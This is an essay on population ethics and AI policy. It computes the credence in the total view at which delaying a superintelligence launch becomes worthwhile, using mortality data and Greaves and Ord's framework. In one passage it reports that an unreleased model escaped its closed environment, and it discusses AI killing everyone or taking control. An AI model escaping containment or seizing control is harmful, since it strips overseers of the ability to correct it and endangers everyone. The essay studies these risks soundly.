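# Break-even credences between the total view and person-affecting views in decisions to delay advanced AI

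## The choice to delay AI and the two moral views that judge it

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Many researchers expect such a system to speed up medicine enormously, perhaps enough to cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Some of the same researchers think it could escape human control and kill everyone. If safety research makes progress over time, delaying the launch lowers the chance of that disaster. But during the delay, people go on dying of conditions that the system might have cured.

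Whether a delay is justified depends partly on facts about medicine and risk, and partly on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will ever exist. If extinction is bad only because it harms the people it kills, a delay has to save more of those people than die because of the wait. If extinction is also bad because it prevents all later generations, a very small reduction in risk can justify a long delay. Someone unsure which view is right can decide using a break-even credence, the degree of confidence in the second view at which launching and waiting are equally good.

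### Launching now or waiting a year

Suppose a company has a finished superintelligent system and can either launch it today or hold it for a year while its researchers keep working on safety. About 170,000 people die every day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which comes to 62 million over the year. Some of them would have lived if the company had launched the system and the launch had gone well. But the extra year of research reduces the risk that the launch kills everybody. Bostrom compares this to a heart patient deciding when to have a dangerous operation, who might get a more skilful surgeon by waiting but might also die before then.

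Bostrom grants that a single launch date is a simplification, since deployment may well come in many small steps. Developers in 2026 faced more complicated decisions than when to launch. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some insiders wanted training to stop altogether. Pausing training and withholding a model are different kinds of delay. A company that withholds a model from the public but still uses it internally postpones part of the benefit and keeps much of the risk.

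The delays under discussion also range from 14 days to many years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, but still argues that developers must slow down. Anthropic's first concrete step is an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If such measures delayed life-saving medicine by their full length, which is far from certain, then at current death rates about 2.4 million people would die during a 14-day delay and about 620 million during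 a ten-year one.

### The total view and the person-affecting view

According to the total view, or totalism, one outcome is better than another if it has a greater sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives. A happy life that begins in the year 3000 adds as much to the sum as an equally happy life today, and extinction would prevent all such future lives.

On a person-affecting view, the only people who count are those who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. Adding happy people is neutral. Greaves and Ord's *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* quotes Jan Narveson's 1973 formula: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Extinction is still terrible on this view because it kills about eight billion people who count, but the absence of their descendants carries no weight.

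Person-affecting views come in two main variants. Presentism restricts moral concern to people who exist at the time of the decision or existed before it, though no choice about AI can change the lives of past people. Necessitarianism restricts it to people who exist whichever option the decision-maker chooses. For example, suppose a government decides in 2026 whether a system will launch in 2040 or 2041, and nothing before 2040 depends on the decision. A girl conceived in 2030 counts for a necessitarian because she will exist either way, but not for a presentist, because she does not exist in 2026.

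For a launch that could happen today, the two variants cover almost the same people, because a catastrophe would stop all further births and even a success would change when couples meet and conceive, and therefore which children they have. Over a long wait, presentism behaves oddly because children born during the wait become present people. A presentist who reconsiders after five years must consider several hundred million more people than at the start.

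It is reasonable to be unsure between the total view and its rivals, because all of them have consequences that most people find hard to accept. The total view implies that for any population of very well-off people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better, which Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. Impossibility theorems show that every way of avoiding this conclusion has some other counterintuitive implication. Person-affecting views also have awkward results. If a policy would make everyone in the year 2300 miserable and would also change who lives then, that misery does not count against the policy at all on either variant as Greaves and Ord define them.

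### One delay, two verdicts

Here is a case in which the two views disagree about the same year of waiting. The numbers are round and purely illustrative.

1. Eight billion people are alive. A successful launch gives each of them a long and healthy life, and a failed launch kills everyone.
2. A launch today has a 90% chance of success, so on average 7,200 million of the people alive now get the long life.
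3. During a year's wait 60 million of them die, and the chance of success rises to 90.5%. The average is then 0.905 × 7,940 million, or about 7,186 million.
4. On the person-affecting view, launching today is better by about 14 million lives.
5. On the total view, success also makes room for, say, 800 billion later people. Half a percentage point of extra safety is worth 4 billion of those lives, which swamps the loss of 14 million, so waiting is better.

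Whether the two views disagree depends on how much waiting reduces the risk. If waiting a year cut the risk from 10% to 9%, about 7,225 million of the people alive now would get the long life on average, compared with 7,200 million if AI were launched today. Both views would then favour waiting. In this example, they agree once the reduction exceeds roughly 0.7 percentage points.

Percentage points matter here because a proportional figure can mislead. A fall from 10% to 9.5% is a cut of 0.5 points, or 5% of the original risk. If the risk starts at 1%, the same 5% cut is only 0.05 points. With eight billion people at stake, the first cut saves 40 million lives in expectation and the second saves 4 million. A claim such as "another year of safety research would halve the risk" is proportional, but the number of lives saved depends on points, so the same proportional improvement saves fewer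 lives when the system is already safer. The benefit of a year of waiting is also not fixed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with set odds, arguing that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

The example also treats the disaster as human extinction. Writers on AI often use the wider term "existential catastrophe", which covers any permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, including futures in which people survive but never regain control of their affairs. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI have this loss of control in mind in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), where they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

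The distinction between existential risk and extinction risk affects the two moral views differently. A stable tyranny that left everyone alive and fairly comfortable might harm existing people much less than death would, yet be almost as bad as extinction on the total view. A disaster that killed nine in ten people but allowed humanity to recover would be nearly as bad as extinction for people alive now, but far less bad on the total view. An estimate of existential risk is therefore a poor substitute for an estimate of extinction risk in the calculation for either view.

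### Credence and expected moral value

A credence is the probability that someone gives to a claim, whether moral or factual. In the simplest case, a decision-maker gives credence c to the total view and 1 − c to the person-affecting view. Greaves and Ord also consider other theories, such as the Average View, on which the value of an outcome is the average well-being of the people in it. They use only the total view and a person-affecting theory for their numerical estimates, because more theories would vastly complicate the arithmetic and would probably not change the qualitative result.

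One way to act on such credences is to follow the theory one finds most probable, which philosophers call "My Favourite Theory". With two views, the recommendation changes at 50% credence, whatever the stakes. Greaves and Ord point out that someone who spreads credence over many theories might have only 10% in the favourite, and could choose an option that is much worse according to the theories that share the other 90%.

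One way to decide between options under moral uncertainty is to compare their expected moral value. The decision-maker multiplies the value each view assigns to an option by their credence in that view, then adds the results. People ordinarily handle factual risk the same way. A cyclist locks a bike even though theft is unlikely on any given day, because locking it is a small inconvenience compared with losing it.

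In the example, a person with 1% credence in the total view should wait. Waiting gains 0.01 × 3,986 million lives on the total view and loses 0.99 × 14 million on the person-affecting view, for a net gain of about 26 million. At a credence of 0.1%, waiting results in a net loss of about 10 million, so the person should launch. The break-even credence, c*, lies between these two values. Because c* is below 1%, people don't need to determine whether their credence in the total view is 20% or 40%, which few could do. The figure can also help a board or a government whose members disagree, since Greaves and Ord suggest that their approach could extend to group decisions.

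Greaves and Ord calculated a break-even credence for extinction risk in general. They assume that humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people born per century, or 70 trillion in all. The present generation can cut the probability of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being. The cut saves 700 million future lives in expectation, and the sacrifice is equivalent to seven million present lives. After subtracting the sacrifice, the stakes are 99 times as large on the total view as on the person-affecting view, so the break-even credence is about 1%. Their case spreads a small loss over everyone alive, whereas a delay to AI takes whole lives from some people and nothing from most.

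Under expected moral value, the break-even credence shrinks towards zero as the possible future population grows, so even someone almost certain that the total view is false ends up acting on it. One can read this uncomfortable result as a reason to reject the method, and Greaves and Ord say they have some sympathy with that reaction. They keep the method because the alternatives also seem to them to have serious problems.

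### The common scale

All of these sums add lives valued by one theory to lives valued by another, which only makes sense if the theories share a unit. Greaves and Ord illustrate the problem with a choice between four people with well-being 50 each and sixteen people with well-being 25 each. The Average View ranks the small group higher by 25, and the total view ranks the large group higher by 200, so with equal credences the combined ranking favors the large group. But nothing in the Average View fixes the size of its unit. Multiplying all its values by a million leaves its own ranking unchanged but reverses the combined one. Some philosophers conclude that comparisons between moral theories are meaningless, in which case no break-even credence exists.

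The total view and a person-affecting view both value an extra healthy year for someone already alive, and they differ only on who else counts. It therefore seems fair to assume that they assign the same value to a given benefit to an existing person. Greaves and Ord call this a content-based comparison. The figures above all rely on it, described there as a common scale.

Other scales are possible, and they can greatly change the break-even credence. Structural methods ignore what the theories are about and rescale them so that each has, in some sense, equal influence. The narrowest version makes the gap in value between launching and waiting the same size on both views. The 800 billion future people then make no difference, and the break-even credence in the example rises from under 1% to exactly 50%. Broader versions rescale over a larger set of options, and Greaves and Ord think that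 under structural methods "all bets are off". The common scale seems better for these two views, because they agree on so much about existing people. But it is still an assumption, and a low break-even credence depends on it at least as much as on any estimate of risk.

Bostrom's 2026 models cover only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal perspective, which includes all possible future generations, for later work. According to a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that work "might never get done". In 2003, Bostrom argued from the impersonal perspective that very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. Greaves and Ord provide a way to combine the two perspectives but do not apply it to AI. Calculating a break-even credence for delaying AI requires combining all three pieces of work.

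## How to calculate the break-even credence

For a given split of credence between the two views, whether a year's delay is worth it depends on three quantities: the share of people who would die because of it, how much it would reduce extinction risk, and the size of the future that extinction would prevent. These are hard to estimate but can be combined with a few lines of arithmetic.

### From two verdicts to one formula

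We can set the value of a successful launch to one person alive now at 1, because on the common scale that value is the same under both views. Dying, whether during the wait or in a catastrophe, counts as 0.

1. On the person-affecting view, a year's delay raises each person's chance of the benefit by Δ, the fall in extinction probability. It also lowers that chance by d, the delay cost, which is the share of people who die during the year and would otherwise have been saved. The delay is therefore worth Δ − d per person alive now.
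2. On the total view, people alive now gain and lose the same amounts, but avoiding extinction also allows later generations to exist. The stakes ratio R measures how much those lives are worth compared with the benefit to people alive now. The delay is worth Δ(1 + R) − d.
3. Weighting each value by credence gives (1 − c)(Δ − d) + c[Δ(1 + R) − d]. Both parts contain Δ − d, so the sum reduces to Δ − d + cΔR.
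4. At break-even this sum is zero. Solving for c gives c* = (d − Δ)/(ΔR).

The top of the fraction is the net loss to people alive now, and the bottom is the gain to later people. In the earlier example with 800 billion later people, R is 100, Δ is 0.5 points and d is 0.675%, so c* is 0.175/(0.5 × 100), or 0.35%. That falls between the 0.1% at which launching was better and the 1% at which waiting was better.

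The delay cost in that example is 0.675%, although 0.75% of the population dies during the year, because the people who die while waiting would have had a 10% chance of being killed by a launch today. The formula ignores a small overlap, less than 0.004 percentage points here, because people who die during the wait gain nothing from the safer launch that follows.

R multiplies Δ but not d because humanity continues after the deaths that occur during a delay. A certain loss of 1% of the world's people and a 1% chance of losing everyone both mean about 80 million expected deaths among people alive now, but only the second puts all later generations at risk. A person-affecting view that simply adds up well-being implies that the two are equally bad.

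Someone who already has a rough credence in the total view may prefer to calculate how much a year's delay must reduce risk to be justified. Rearranging the formula gives a required risk reduction of d/(1 + cR), which is d at zero credence and half of d at a credence of 1/R. With R at 100 and d at 0.75%, most of the fall comes from the first few percentage points of credence: a credence of 1% lowers the requirement from 0.75 percentage points to 0.375, a credence of 10% lowers it to 0.068, and certainty lowers it to 0.0074.

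Bostrom's 2026 analysis of existing people is equivalent to setting c to zero, which removes the cΔR term. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that he cares about future generations, and that this concern falls outside the scope of Bostrom's calculation. The formula is one way to include that concern, weighted by a person's credence in the total view. It still simplifies by assuming that a launch either succeeds or kills everyone, and that waiting doesn't change the size or quality of the later population.

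### When credence makes no difference

If Δ is larger than d, the formula returns a negative number. The delay then saves more people alive now than die because of it, so both views favour it and the decision doesn't depend on population ethics.

At the other extreme, c* is above 1 when Δ is smaller than d/(1 + R). Even someone certain of the total view should then launch, because the delay would reduce risk by too little. With R at 10 and d at 0.75%, a one-year delay has to reduce risk by at least 0.068 percentage points before anyone should wait.

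A delay might also remove no risk, or add some, for example if a more careless developer launches first. When Δ is zero, the formula has no solution and both views favour launching. When Δ is negative, the formula again gives a negative c*, but now both views favour launching. A negative c* can therefore be interpreted only once the sign of Δ is known.

The two views disagree only when Δ is between d/(1 + R) and d. If R is 100 and d is 0.75%, that range runs from 0.0074 to 0.75 percentage points, about a hundredfold difference. A larger future population lowers the bottom of the range but doesn't change the top, so the views agree whenever a year of waiting removes more than 0.75 percentage points of risk, however many people might live later.

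### Some worked values

The table applies the formula with d at 0.75%, close to the share of humanity that dies each year. The values of Δ and R are illustrative, not published estimates.

| Risk removed by a year's delay (Δ) | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 | R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | both favour delay | both favour delay | both favour delay | both favour delay |
| 0.5 points | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
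| 0.1 points | 65% | 6.5% | 0.65% | 0.065% |
| 0.01 points | no credence enough | 74% | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 0.001 points | no credence enough | no credence enough | 75% | 7.5% |

For the entry at 0.1 points and R = 10, people alive now lose 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 points on balance, and later people gain 0.1 × 10 = 1 point. Dividing the loss by the gain gives a break-even credence, c*, of 65%. Raising R to 10,000 makes the gain 1,000 times larger but does not change the loss, so c* falls to 0.065%.

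When Δ is much smaller than d, c* is roughly d/(ΔR), so Δ and R matter only through their product. If someone overestimates the future tenfold and underestimates the risk reduction tenfold, the errors nearly cancel. Two tenfold errors in the same direction make c* wrong by a factor of about a hundred. The approximation fails as Δ approaches d, because c* then falls to zero.

No threshold in the table lies between 7.5% and 65%, so a person with 10% credence in the total view and a person with 60% would make the same choice in every cell. The gap exists partly because most steps in the table are tenfold, and finer steps would fill it. But estimates of Δ and R can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, whereas few people who have thought about population ethics could change their credence by that much without fundamentally changing their minds. For most people, uncertainty about risk and the size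 of the future therefore matters more than uncertainty about the total view.

### Greaves and Ord's calculation

Greaves and Ord obtained their 1% threshold from a slightly different model. They compare a "Safe" policy with a "Risky" one that makes the present generation a little better off. The Risky policy usually does no harm, and later generations live just as they would have under the Safe policy. Occasionally it leads to extinction, which the model represents as no generation existing after the present one.

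Their inputs convert easily into the terms used here. R is 10,000, because the future lasts 10,000 centuries and each has as many people as the present generation. The sacrifice of 0.1% of lifetime well-being is d, and the one-in-100,000 cut in risk makes Δ 0.001 percentage points. On the total view, the policy gains ΔR, which is 10% of the present generation's lifetime well-being. Subtracting d leaves a net gain of 9.9%, and dividing that by d gives their ratio of 99.

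In this model, extinction does not harm people alive now, who live out their lives but have no successors. The person-affecting value of the safe policy is therefore −d, rather than Δ − d as in the formula for AI. The break-even credence is d/(ΔR), or exactly 1%. If extinction also killed the present generation, it would be 0.99%. The difference is small in this example because the sacrifice is a hundred times larger than the risk reduction.

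An uncontrolled superintelligence would kill people who are alive today, and leaving their deaths out of the calculation can change the threshold a great deal. A year of safety work might prevent nearly as many of these deaths, in expectation, as the wait would cause. If d is 0.75%, Δ is 0.5 points and R is 100, leaving them out triples the threshold from 0.5% to 1.5%. If Δ is 1 point, leaving them out gives a threshold of 0.75%, even though both views favour delay.

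### Why their threshold is a ratio

Greaves and Ord say that credence in the total view has to exceed about 1% of the credence in person-affecting theories. If a person considers no other theories, this means a credence of about 1% in the total view, since odds of 1 to 99 are the same as a probability of 1%. If the person also takes other theories seriously, the required credence in the total view is lower.

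A theory on which all options are equally good favours neither launching nor waiting, so no amount of credence in it affects the ranking. Greaves and Ord give the example of someone with 99.9% credence in such a theory and 0.05% in each of two others. That person should rank options as if they had 50% credence in each of the two others.

The break-even credence c* is therefore the total view's share of the combined credence in the total view and the person-affecting view. Suppose a government adviser gives 20% to the total view, 5% to the person-affecting view and 75% to theories on which neither option is better. The adviser's effective c is 20/25, or 80%, which is enough to justify delay in the 65% cell of the table, although 20% alone looks far too low. If the remaining 75% is instead in theories on which one option is better, the adviser has to include them in the calculation too.

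### The same calculation for a year's delay

Keeping Greaves and Ord's population figures but replacing their sacrifice with a one-year delay changes two inputs. The cost rises from 0.1% of well-being to 0.75% of lives, and the risk reduction becomes whatever a year of safety research achieves. If it removes 0.1 points:

1. The present generation loses 0.75% of its members to the wait and saves 0.1% of them in expectation. Out of seven billion people, the net loss is 45.5 million.
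2. The total view adds 0.1% of 70 trillion later lives, or 70 billion.
3. After subtracting the present loss, the stakes on the total view are about 1,540 times as large as on the person-affecting view.
4. The break-even credence is about 0.065%.

This threshold is about one-fifteenth of the original 1%. The delay harms present people several times more than the original sacrifice, but it reduces risk by a hundred times as much. If a year's delay reduced risk by only the original 1 in 100,000, the threshold would rise to 7.5%. To match the original 1%, the year's delay would have to reduce risk by 0.0074 percentage points, or about 1 in 13,500.

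The population figures alone may not give the right stakes ratio, R, because R also depends on how much a present person and a later person each stand to gain. In Greaves and Ord's model, people in every century live for 100 years. If a successful launch let people alive now live for 1,000 years while later people still lived for 100, each present person would have ten times as much to gain. R would then be 1,000, and the threshold for a reduction of 0.1 points would be 0.65%. If later people also lived for 1,000 years and their number stayed the same, R would return to 10,000.

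### What happens as the possible future grows

In the formula, multiplying R by ten divides c* by ten, so c* approaches zero as R grows. For example, if d is 0.75% and Δ is 0.1 points, someone with a credence of one in a million in the total view should still delay once R exceeds 6.5 million.

Greaves and Ord prove a more general version of this result, which covers the Average View, two "variable value" views on which additional people matter less as the population grows, presentism and necessitarianism. The amount by which the total view favours the safe policy grows without limit as the possible future population grows, while the amount by which any rival view favours the risky policy stays below a fixed ceiling. So for anyone with non-zero credence in the total view, that view determines the choice once the possible future population is large enough. Greaves and Ord call this overpowering.

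To avoid being overpowered, a theory would have to prefer the risky policy more strongly the larger the threatened future. Greaves and Ord mention a "Reverse Total View", which ranks outcomes in the opposite order to the total view, but call it completely implausible. They know of no serious theory that avoids being overpowered in this way, though they haven't proved that none could.

The space settlement example produces a far lower threshold than the extinction risk example. In it, 100,000 settled planets each last 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half the quality of life. Present people lose 10% of their quality of life for a century. The gain on the total view is then about 100 million times the loss on a person-affecting view, so a credence of one in 100 million in the total view is enough to favour settlement. With only ten settlements lasting 1,000 years each,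 the ratio falls to around 50 and the threshold rises to about 2%. Very low thresholds depend on assumptions about the far future that nobody can check.

Critical-level views are a partial exception to overpowering. On these views, adding a person improves the world only if that person's well-being exceeds some fixed level. The total view is the special case where the level is zero. Greaves and Ord show that credences in several such views act together like a single view with an averaged level. For example, 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with critical level α are equivalent to 50% credence in a view with level α/5.

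This changes R because later people contribute only their well-being above the averaged level. If their lives are worth 50 units each and the averaged level is 10, R falls by a fifth and c* rises by a quarter. If the level is above 50, R becomes negative. Extinction would then prevent lives that count negatively, and a large enough population would push the decision towards launching. Greaves and Ord think it reasonable to expect later lives to be good enough to avoid this reversal. Someone who expects mediocre lives or favours a very high critical level could disagree.

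Credence in the Average View may also favour safety more than it first appears. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) examines choices made against a large background population that exists whatever anyone does. As this population grows, the average and variable value views come to rank options like views that add up value. The paper also argues that real background populations are much larger than the number of people alive now or in the near future, which makes avoiding existential catastrophe considerably more important on the Average View. If Z people exist anyway with average welfare z, adding X people with average welfare x changes the overall average by X(x − z)/(Z + X). When Z is much larger than X, the change is nearly proportional to X, so each additional person counts almost equally. But the change is positive only if the added people are better off than the background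 average.

### The dependence on a common scale

All these thresholds depend on the common scale. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, consider it the intuitively obvious way to compare total utilitarianism with a version that counts only existing people. They also accept that two theories can rank all options identically but differ in how much everything matters. If the total view's unit were a hundredth as large, the 6.5% entry in the table would become 87%. Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, asks how anyone can make sense of comparing reasons to create people with reasons to benefit existing ones in this way. Greaves and Ord report that overpowering still occurs in some cases under structural scalings, but they leave open whether it would occur with realistic numbers.

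### How far to trust a very low threshold

Greaves and Ord accept that some overpowering results are absurd. For example, if someone is more than 99.9999% sure that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely bad, a tiny credence that it is extremely good should not lead them to do it. They also discuss Pascal's Mugging, a case adapted from Bostrom in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any finite reward you name. If you give the story any credence at all, some reward is large enough that maximising expected value seems to require handing over the wallet.

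On the other hand, people sensibly insure their homes even though the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1%. Greaves and Ord think extinction risk is more like insurance, for two reasons. First, they think that, given the state of the debate, an honest inquirer should probably have a combined credence of at least 1% in the total view and related critical-level views. Second, they think the resulting advice is not repugnant, because most people already think extinction would be very bad and the advice overrides only mild preferences to the contrary.

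The first reason applies reasonably well to AI. At a credence of 1%, delay comes out ahead in the table whenever a year's delay reduces risk by 0.1 percentage points and R is at least 1,000. The second reason is weaker here. With that reduction in risk, a year's delay means a net loss of 0.65% of people alive now, or about 52 million out of eight billion, and a person-affecting objection to that loss is hard to call mild. Someone who accepts Greaves and Ord's reasoning for small, evenly shared sacrifices could reasonably hesitate to apply it to this one.

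Greaves and Ord are less comfortable with a more abstract implication. For any world full of very well-off people, expected moral value ranks some much larger world above it, even if every life in the larger world is at best barely above the averaged critical level. This holds even for someone with almost no credence in the total view. They concede that this implication resembles Pascal's Mugging and is a more plausible reason to reject the method. They would prefer to repair the method only for cases that combine extreme stakes with tiny probabilities. But they offer no argument against readers who reject the whole method because of the extinction result.

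MacAskill and his colleagues are less worried. They agree that the total view swamps a view limited to existing people, since it counts at least tens of trillions of people rather than about seven billion, but they deny that this discredits the comparison. They argue that a moral theory with more at stake should carry more weight, just as a physical hypothesis does. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That possibility dominated any calculation of whether to go ahead until physicists had ruled it out, and nobody concluded that burning the atmosphere must be less bad than it seemed. MacAskill and his colleagues find it troubling that maximising an expectation can favour actions with almost no chance of doing good, but regard this as a problem for decision theory as a whole.

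Whether a decision-maker is in that position depends on their actual credence in the total view and the chance that the delay makes a difference, so a low threshold alone does not put them there. A person with 20% credence in the total view who expects a one-year delay to reduce extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points is acting on a 1 in 5,000 chance that the total view is true and the delay prevents extinction. People insure against risks this small. With a credence of one in a million, the chance falls to one in a billion, and the comparison with the mugger is much harder to dismiss.

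## Estimating what a delay costs people alive now

The simplest estimate of the delay cost, d, is the share of humanity that dies in a year. In UN projections tabulated by StatisticsTimes (2025), that share is 0.77% for 2026, based on 63.6 million deaths among 8.3 billion people, or about 174,000 deaths a day. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day is close to the UN figure for 2024. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) gives the same annual rate for 2025, with 63 million deaths among about 8.2 billion people.

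These totals include babies who are born and die within the same year, who were not alive when the delay began. Leaving them out brings the rate close to 0.75%, the value in the earlier examples. The rate will rise as the world's population ages. The UN expects 0.79% in 2030 and 0.87% in 2040, so a larger share of people would die during a one-year delay if it came later.

An estimate of d starts with the death rate, but it also depends on what AI medicine could prevent, how quickly treatment reaches people, and how much health would have improved anyway.

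### How many people die during a longer wait

The yearly risk of dying rises from 0.07% at age 10 to 0.16% at 30, 1.03% at 60 and 5.86% at 80, according to the UN's life table for 2026, as reproduced on the statistics site GeoRank. The second and third columns below come from applying the life table, with death rates fixed at their 2026 level, to the number of people in each five-year age group, taken from Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*. The last column uses Bostrom's assumption that everyone faces the same 2.5% yearly risk.

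| Length of wait | Share of people alive now who die | Number of people | Share at a constant 2.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.75% | 62 million | 2.5% |
| 5 years | 3.9% | 320 million | 12% |
| 10 years | 8.2% | 680 million | 22% |
| 20 years | 18% | 1.5 billion | 39% |
| 30 years | 30% | 2.5 billion | 53% |

The number of people alive today who die each year rises during a long delay because they grow older. It averages about 1.2% of the original population per year in the third decade. For the same reason, a ten-year delay means about 680 million deaths, rather than the 620 million given by multiplying current yearly deaths by ten.

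The UN projects a similar total of 685 million deaths for 2026 to 2035. Roughly 40 million of these would be deaths of children born after the decade begins, whom a presentist deciding in 2026 would not count.

### The constant hazard of 1 in 40

Bostrom starts from a global life expectancy at birth of about 73 years, subtracts the median age of a little over 30, and rounds the difference to 40 remaining years. He then gives everyone a yearly chance of dying, or hazard, of 1/40 until AI launches. With a constant hazard, average remaining life is exactly 1 divided by the hazard, so 1/40 gives 40 years. The share of people dead after t years is 1 − e^(−t/40), which is 22% after ten years.

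The same average of 40 remaining years is compatible with far fewer early deaths. If everyone alive today had exactly 40 more years, nobody would die for four decades. Real mortality lies between that extreme and a constant yearly risk of 2.5%. People under 70 make up 93% of the world's population, and nearly all of them have a yearly risk below 2.5%. That rate is about 35 times the true risk for a 10-year-old and less than half the true risk for an 80-year-old.

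The constant hazard overstates deaths about threefold in the first five years and nearly twofold after 30 years. It implies roughly 205 million deaths in the first year, whereas about 70 million people died in 2021, at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. The error reverses after about 70 years, because the constant hazard leaves too many people alive at very old ages.

An average of 40 years is also slightly too low. The life table gives about 45, because people who have survived childhood can expect to reach a greater age than a newborn can. Using 45 barely helps, though, since a hazard of 1/45 is still 2.2% a year. Spreading the risk evenly across ages causes most of the error and tends to make the best delay for existing people look too short.

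### What AI medicine could prevent

Bostrom assumes that a successful launch gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 1 in 1,400 a year. At that rate, 5.9 million people would still die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. AI would therefore prevent about 91% of the deaths in 2026. Bostrom considers this conservative because superintelligence might also reduce accidents, infections and suicide.

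Medicine that cured particular diseases without stopping ageing would achieve much less. An 85-year-old who survives cancer is still at high risk of heart failure or a stroke. In the life table, the risk of dying doubles about every eight years between 60 and 80. Halving the death rate at every age would therefore lengthen lives by only about eight years, even though it would prevent half the deaths in a given year.

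A cure also has to reach people. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) estimates that more spending on existing low-cost measures, such as vaccines, skilled birth attendants and nutritional supplements, would save millions of lives over the next decade. Almost five million children under five died in 2023, 95% of them in countries whose populations will probably keep growing until at least 2054. Many of these children died of causes that medicine can already prevent. Superintelligence might make the world rich enough to treat everyone, but whether everyone got treatment would depend on politics and distribution as well as medicine.

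### The lag before treatment arrives

AI can speed up the search for new drugs more easily than it can speed up the trials that test whether they work. Suppose researchers give an anti-ageing drug to 1,000 people aged 60 and a placebo to another 1,000. About ten people a year would die in the placebo group. Even if the drug halved the death rate, the trial would need about four years to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 10,000 people in each group, it would need about five months, plus the time to recruit them. More money and volunteers can therefore shorten the wait for evidence considerably, as could a blood test that reliably predicted survival.

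Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then be scaled up worldwide. In his models, though, mortality falls as soon as superintelligence launches. Amodei allows for some lag in his view that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, but this is a forecast, and it gives little indication of how soon the cures would reach everyone.

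A lag between launch and treatment can raise d. A delay to the launch pushes back the whole medical timetable. If treatment reaches the world ten years after launch, the lives lost to a one-year delay are those of people who die in the eleventh year instead of the first. People alive today will be older by then, so d is about 0.9%, compared with 0.75% if treatment were immediate. If access instead spreads evenly over the ten years after launch, the delay causes a tenth of the deaths in each of those years, for a total of 0.82% of people alive today.

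Delaying the launch does less harm to people alive now if some of the work that would otherwise follow it can be done during the delay. Regulators could expand trial capacity and weaker AI systems could search for drugs while developers hold back the most capable one. A year's delay to the launch might then delay the medicine by nine months or less.

### Medical progress during the delay

Death rates have been falling for decades without superintelligence. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* estimates that age-adjusted mortality fell by 62.8% between 1950 and 2019, or about 1.4% a year. If that pace continued, 7.6% of people alive now would die during a ten-year delay, compared with 8.2% if death rates stayed fixed. For a one-year delay, the difference is negligible.

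Life expectancy may rise more slowly in future. The United Nations expects it to go from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054, about half the pace since 1995. Everyone aged 25 or over in 2050 was already alive in 2025, so the UN's population projections can be used to estimate how many people alive now will die by 2050. *Population Projections by Country to 2100* gives a world total of 9.66 billion for 2050, and Liu (2024), in *How many children under 5 worldwide?*, gives 3.25 billion people under 25. The remaining 6.41 billion are 78% of the people alive in 2025, so 22% will have died. If death rates stayed at their 2026 level, 24% would have died.

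A breakthrough against aging would reduce the risk of dying during a delay far more. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that, even without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait would then carry less risk of death than ten years do under current conditions, because people would spend five years at the full rate and 45 at a tenth of it.

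Mortality could also rise. Bostrom mentions AI-assisted bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones and a major war. He thinks a dramatic change around the time superintelligence becomes possible is more likely to be for the worse. Deaths from such causes add to d only if an earlier launch would have prevented them.

### A worked case

The table applies each adjustment in turn to a one-year delay of a system that has a 10% chance of killing everyone if it launches today. The death rates and their past decline come from the data above, and the 91% follows from Bostrom's assumption about rejuvenation. The other assumptions are illustrative.

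| Adjustment | Assumption | d after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A launch would save everyone who dies in the first year | 0.75% |
| Lag | Access spreads evenly over the ten years after launch | 0.82% |
| Progress without superintelligence | Death rates fall by 1.4% a year | 0.76% |
| Preventable share | Treatment could prevent 91% of deaths | 0.69% |
| Access | Treatment eventually reaches 80% of those who need it | 0.55% |
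| Work during the delay | Medicine arrives nine months later instead of twelve | 0.41% |
| Chance of failure | A launch today has a 90% chance of success | 0.37% |

The adjustments halve the estimate, from about 62 million people to 31 million. The adjustments for access and for work during the delay affect the estimate most, but have the least evidence behind them. d would be 0.62% if treatment reached everyone and arrived a full year later, and 0.16% if it reached half of those who need it and arrived six months later.

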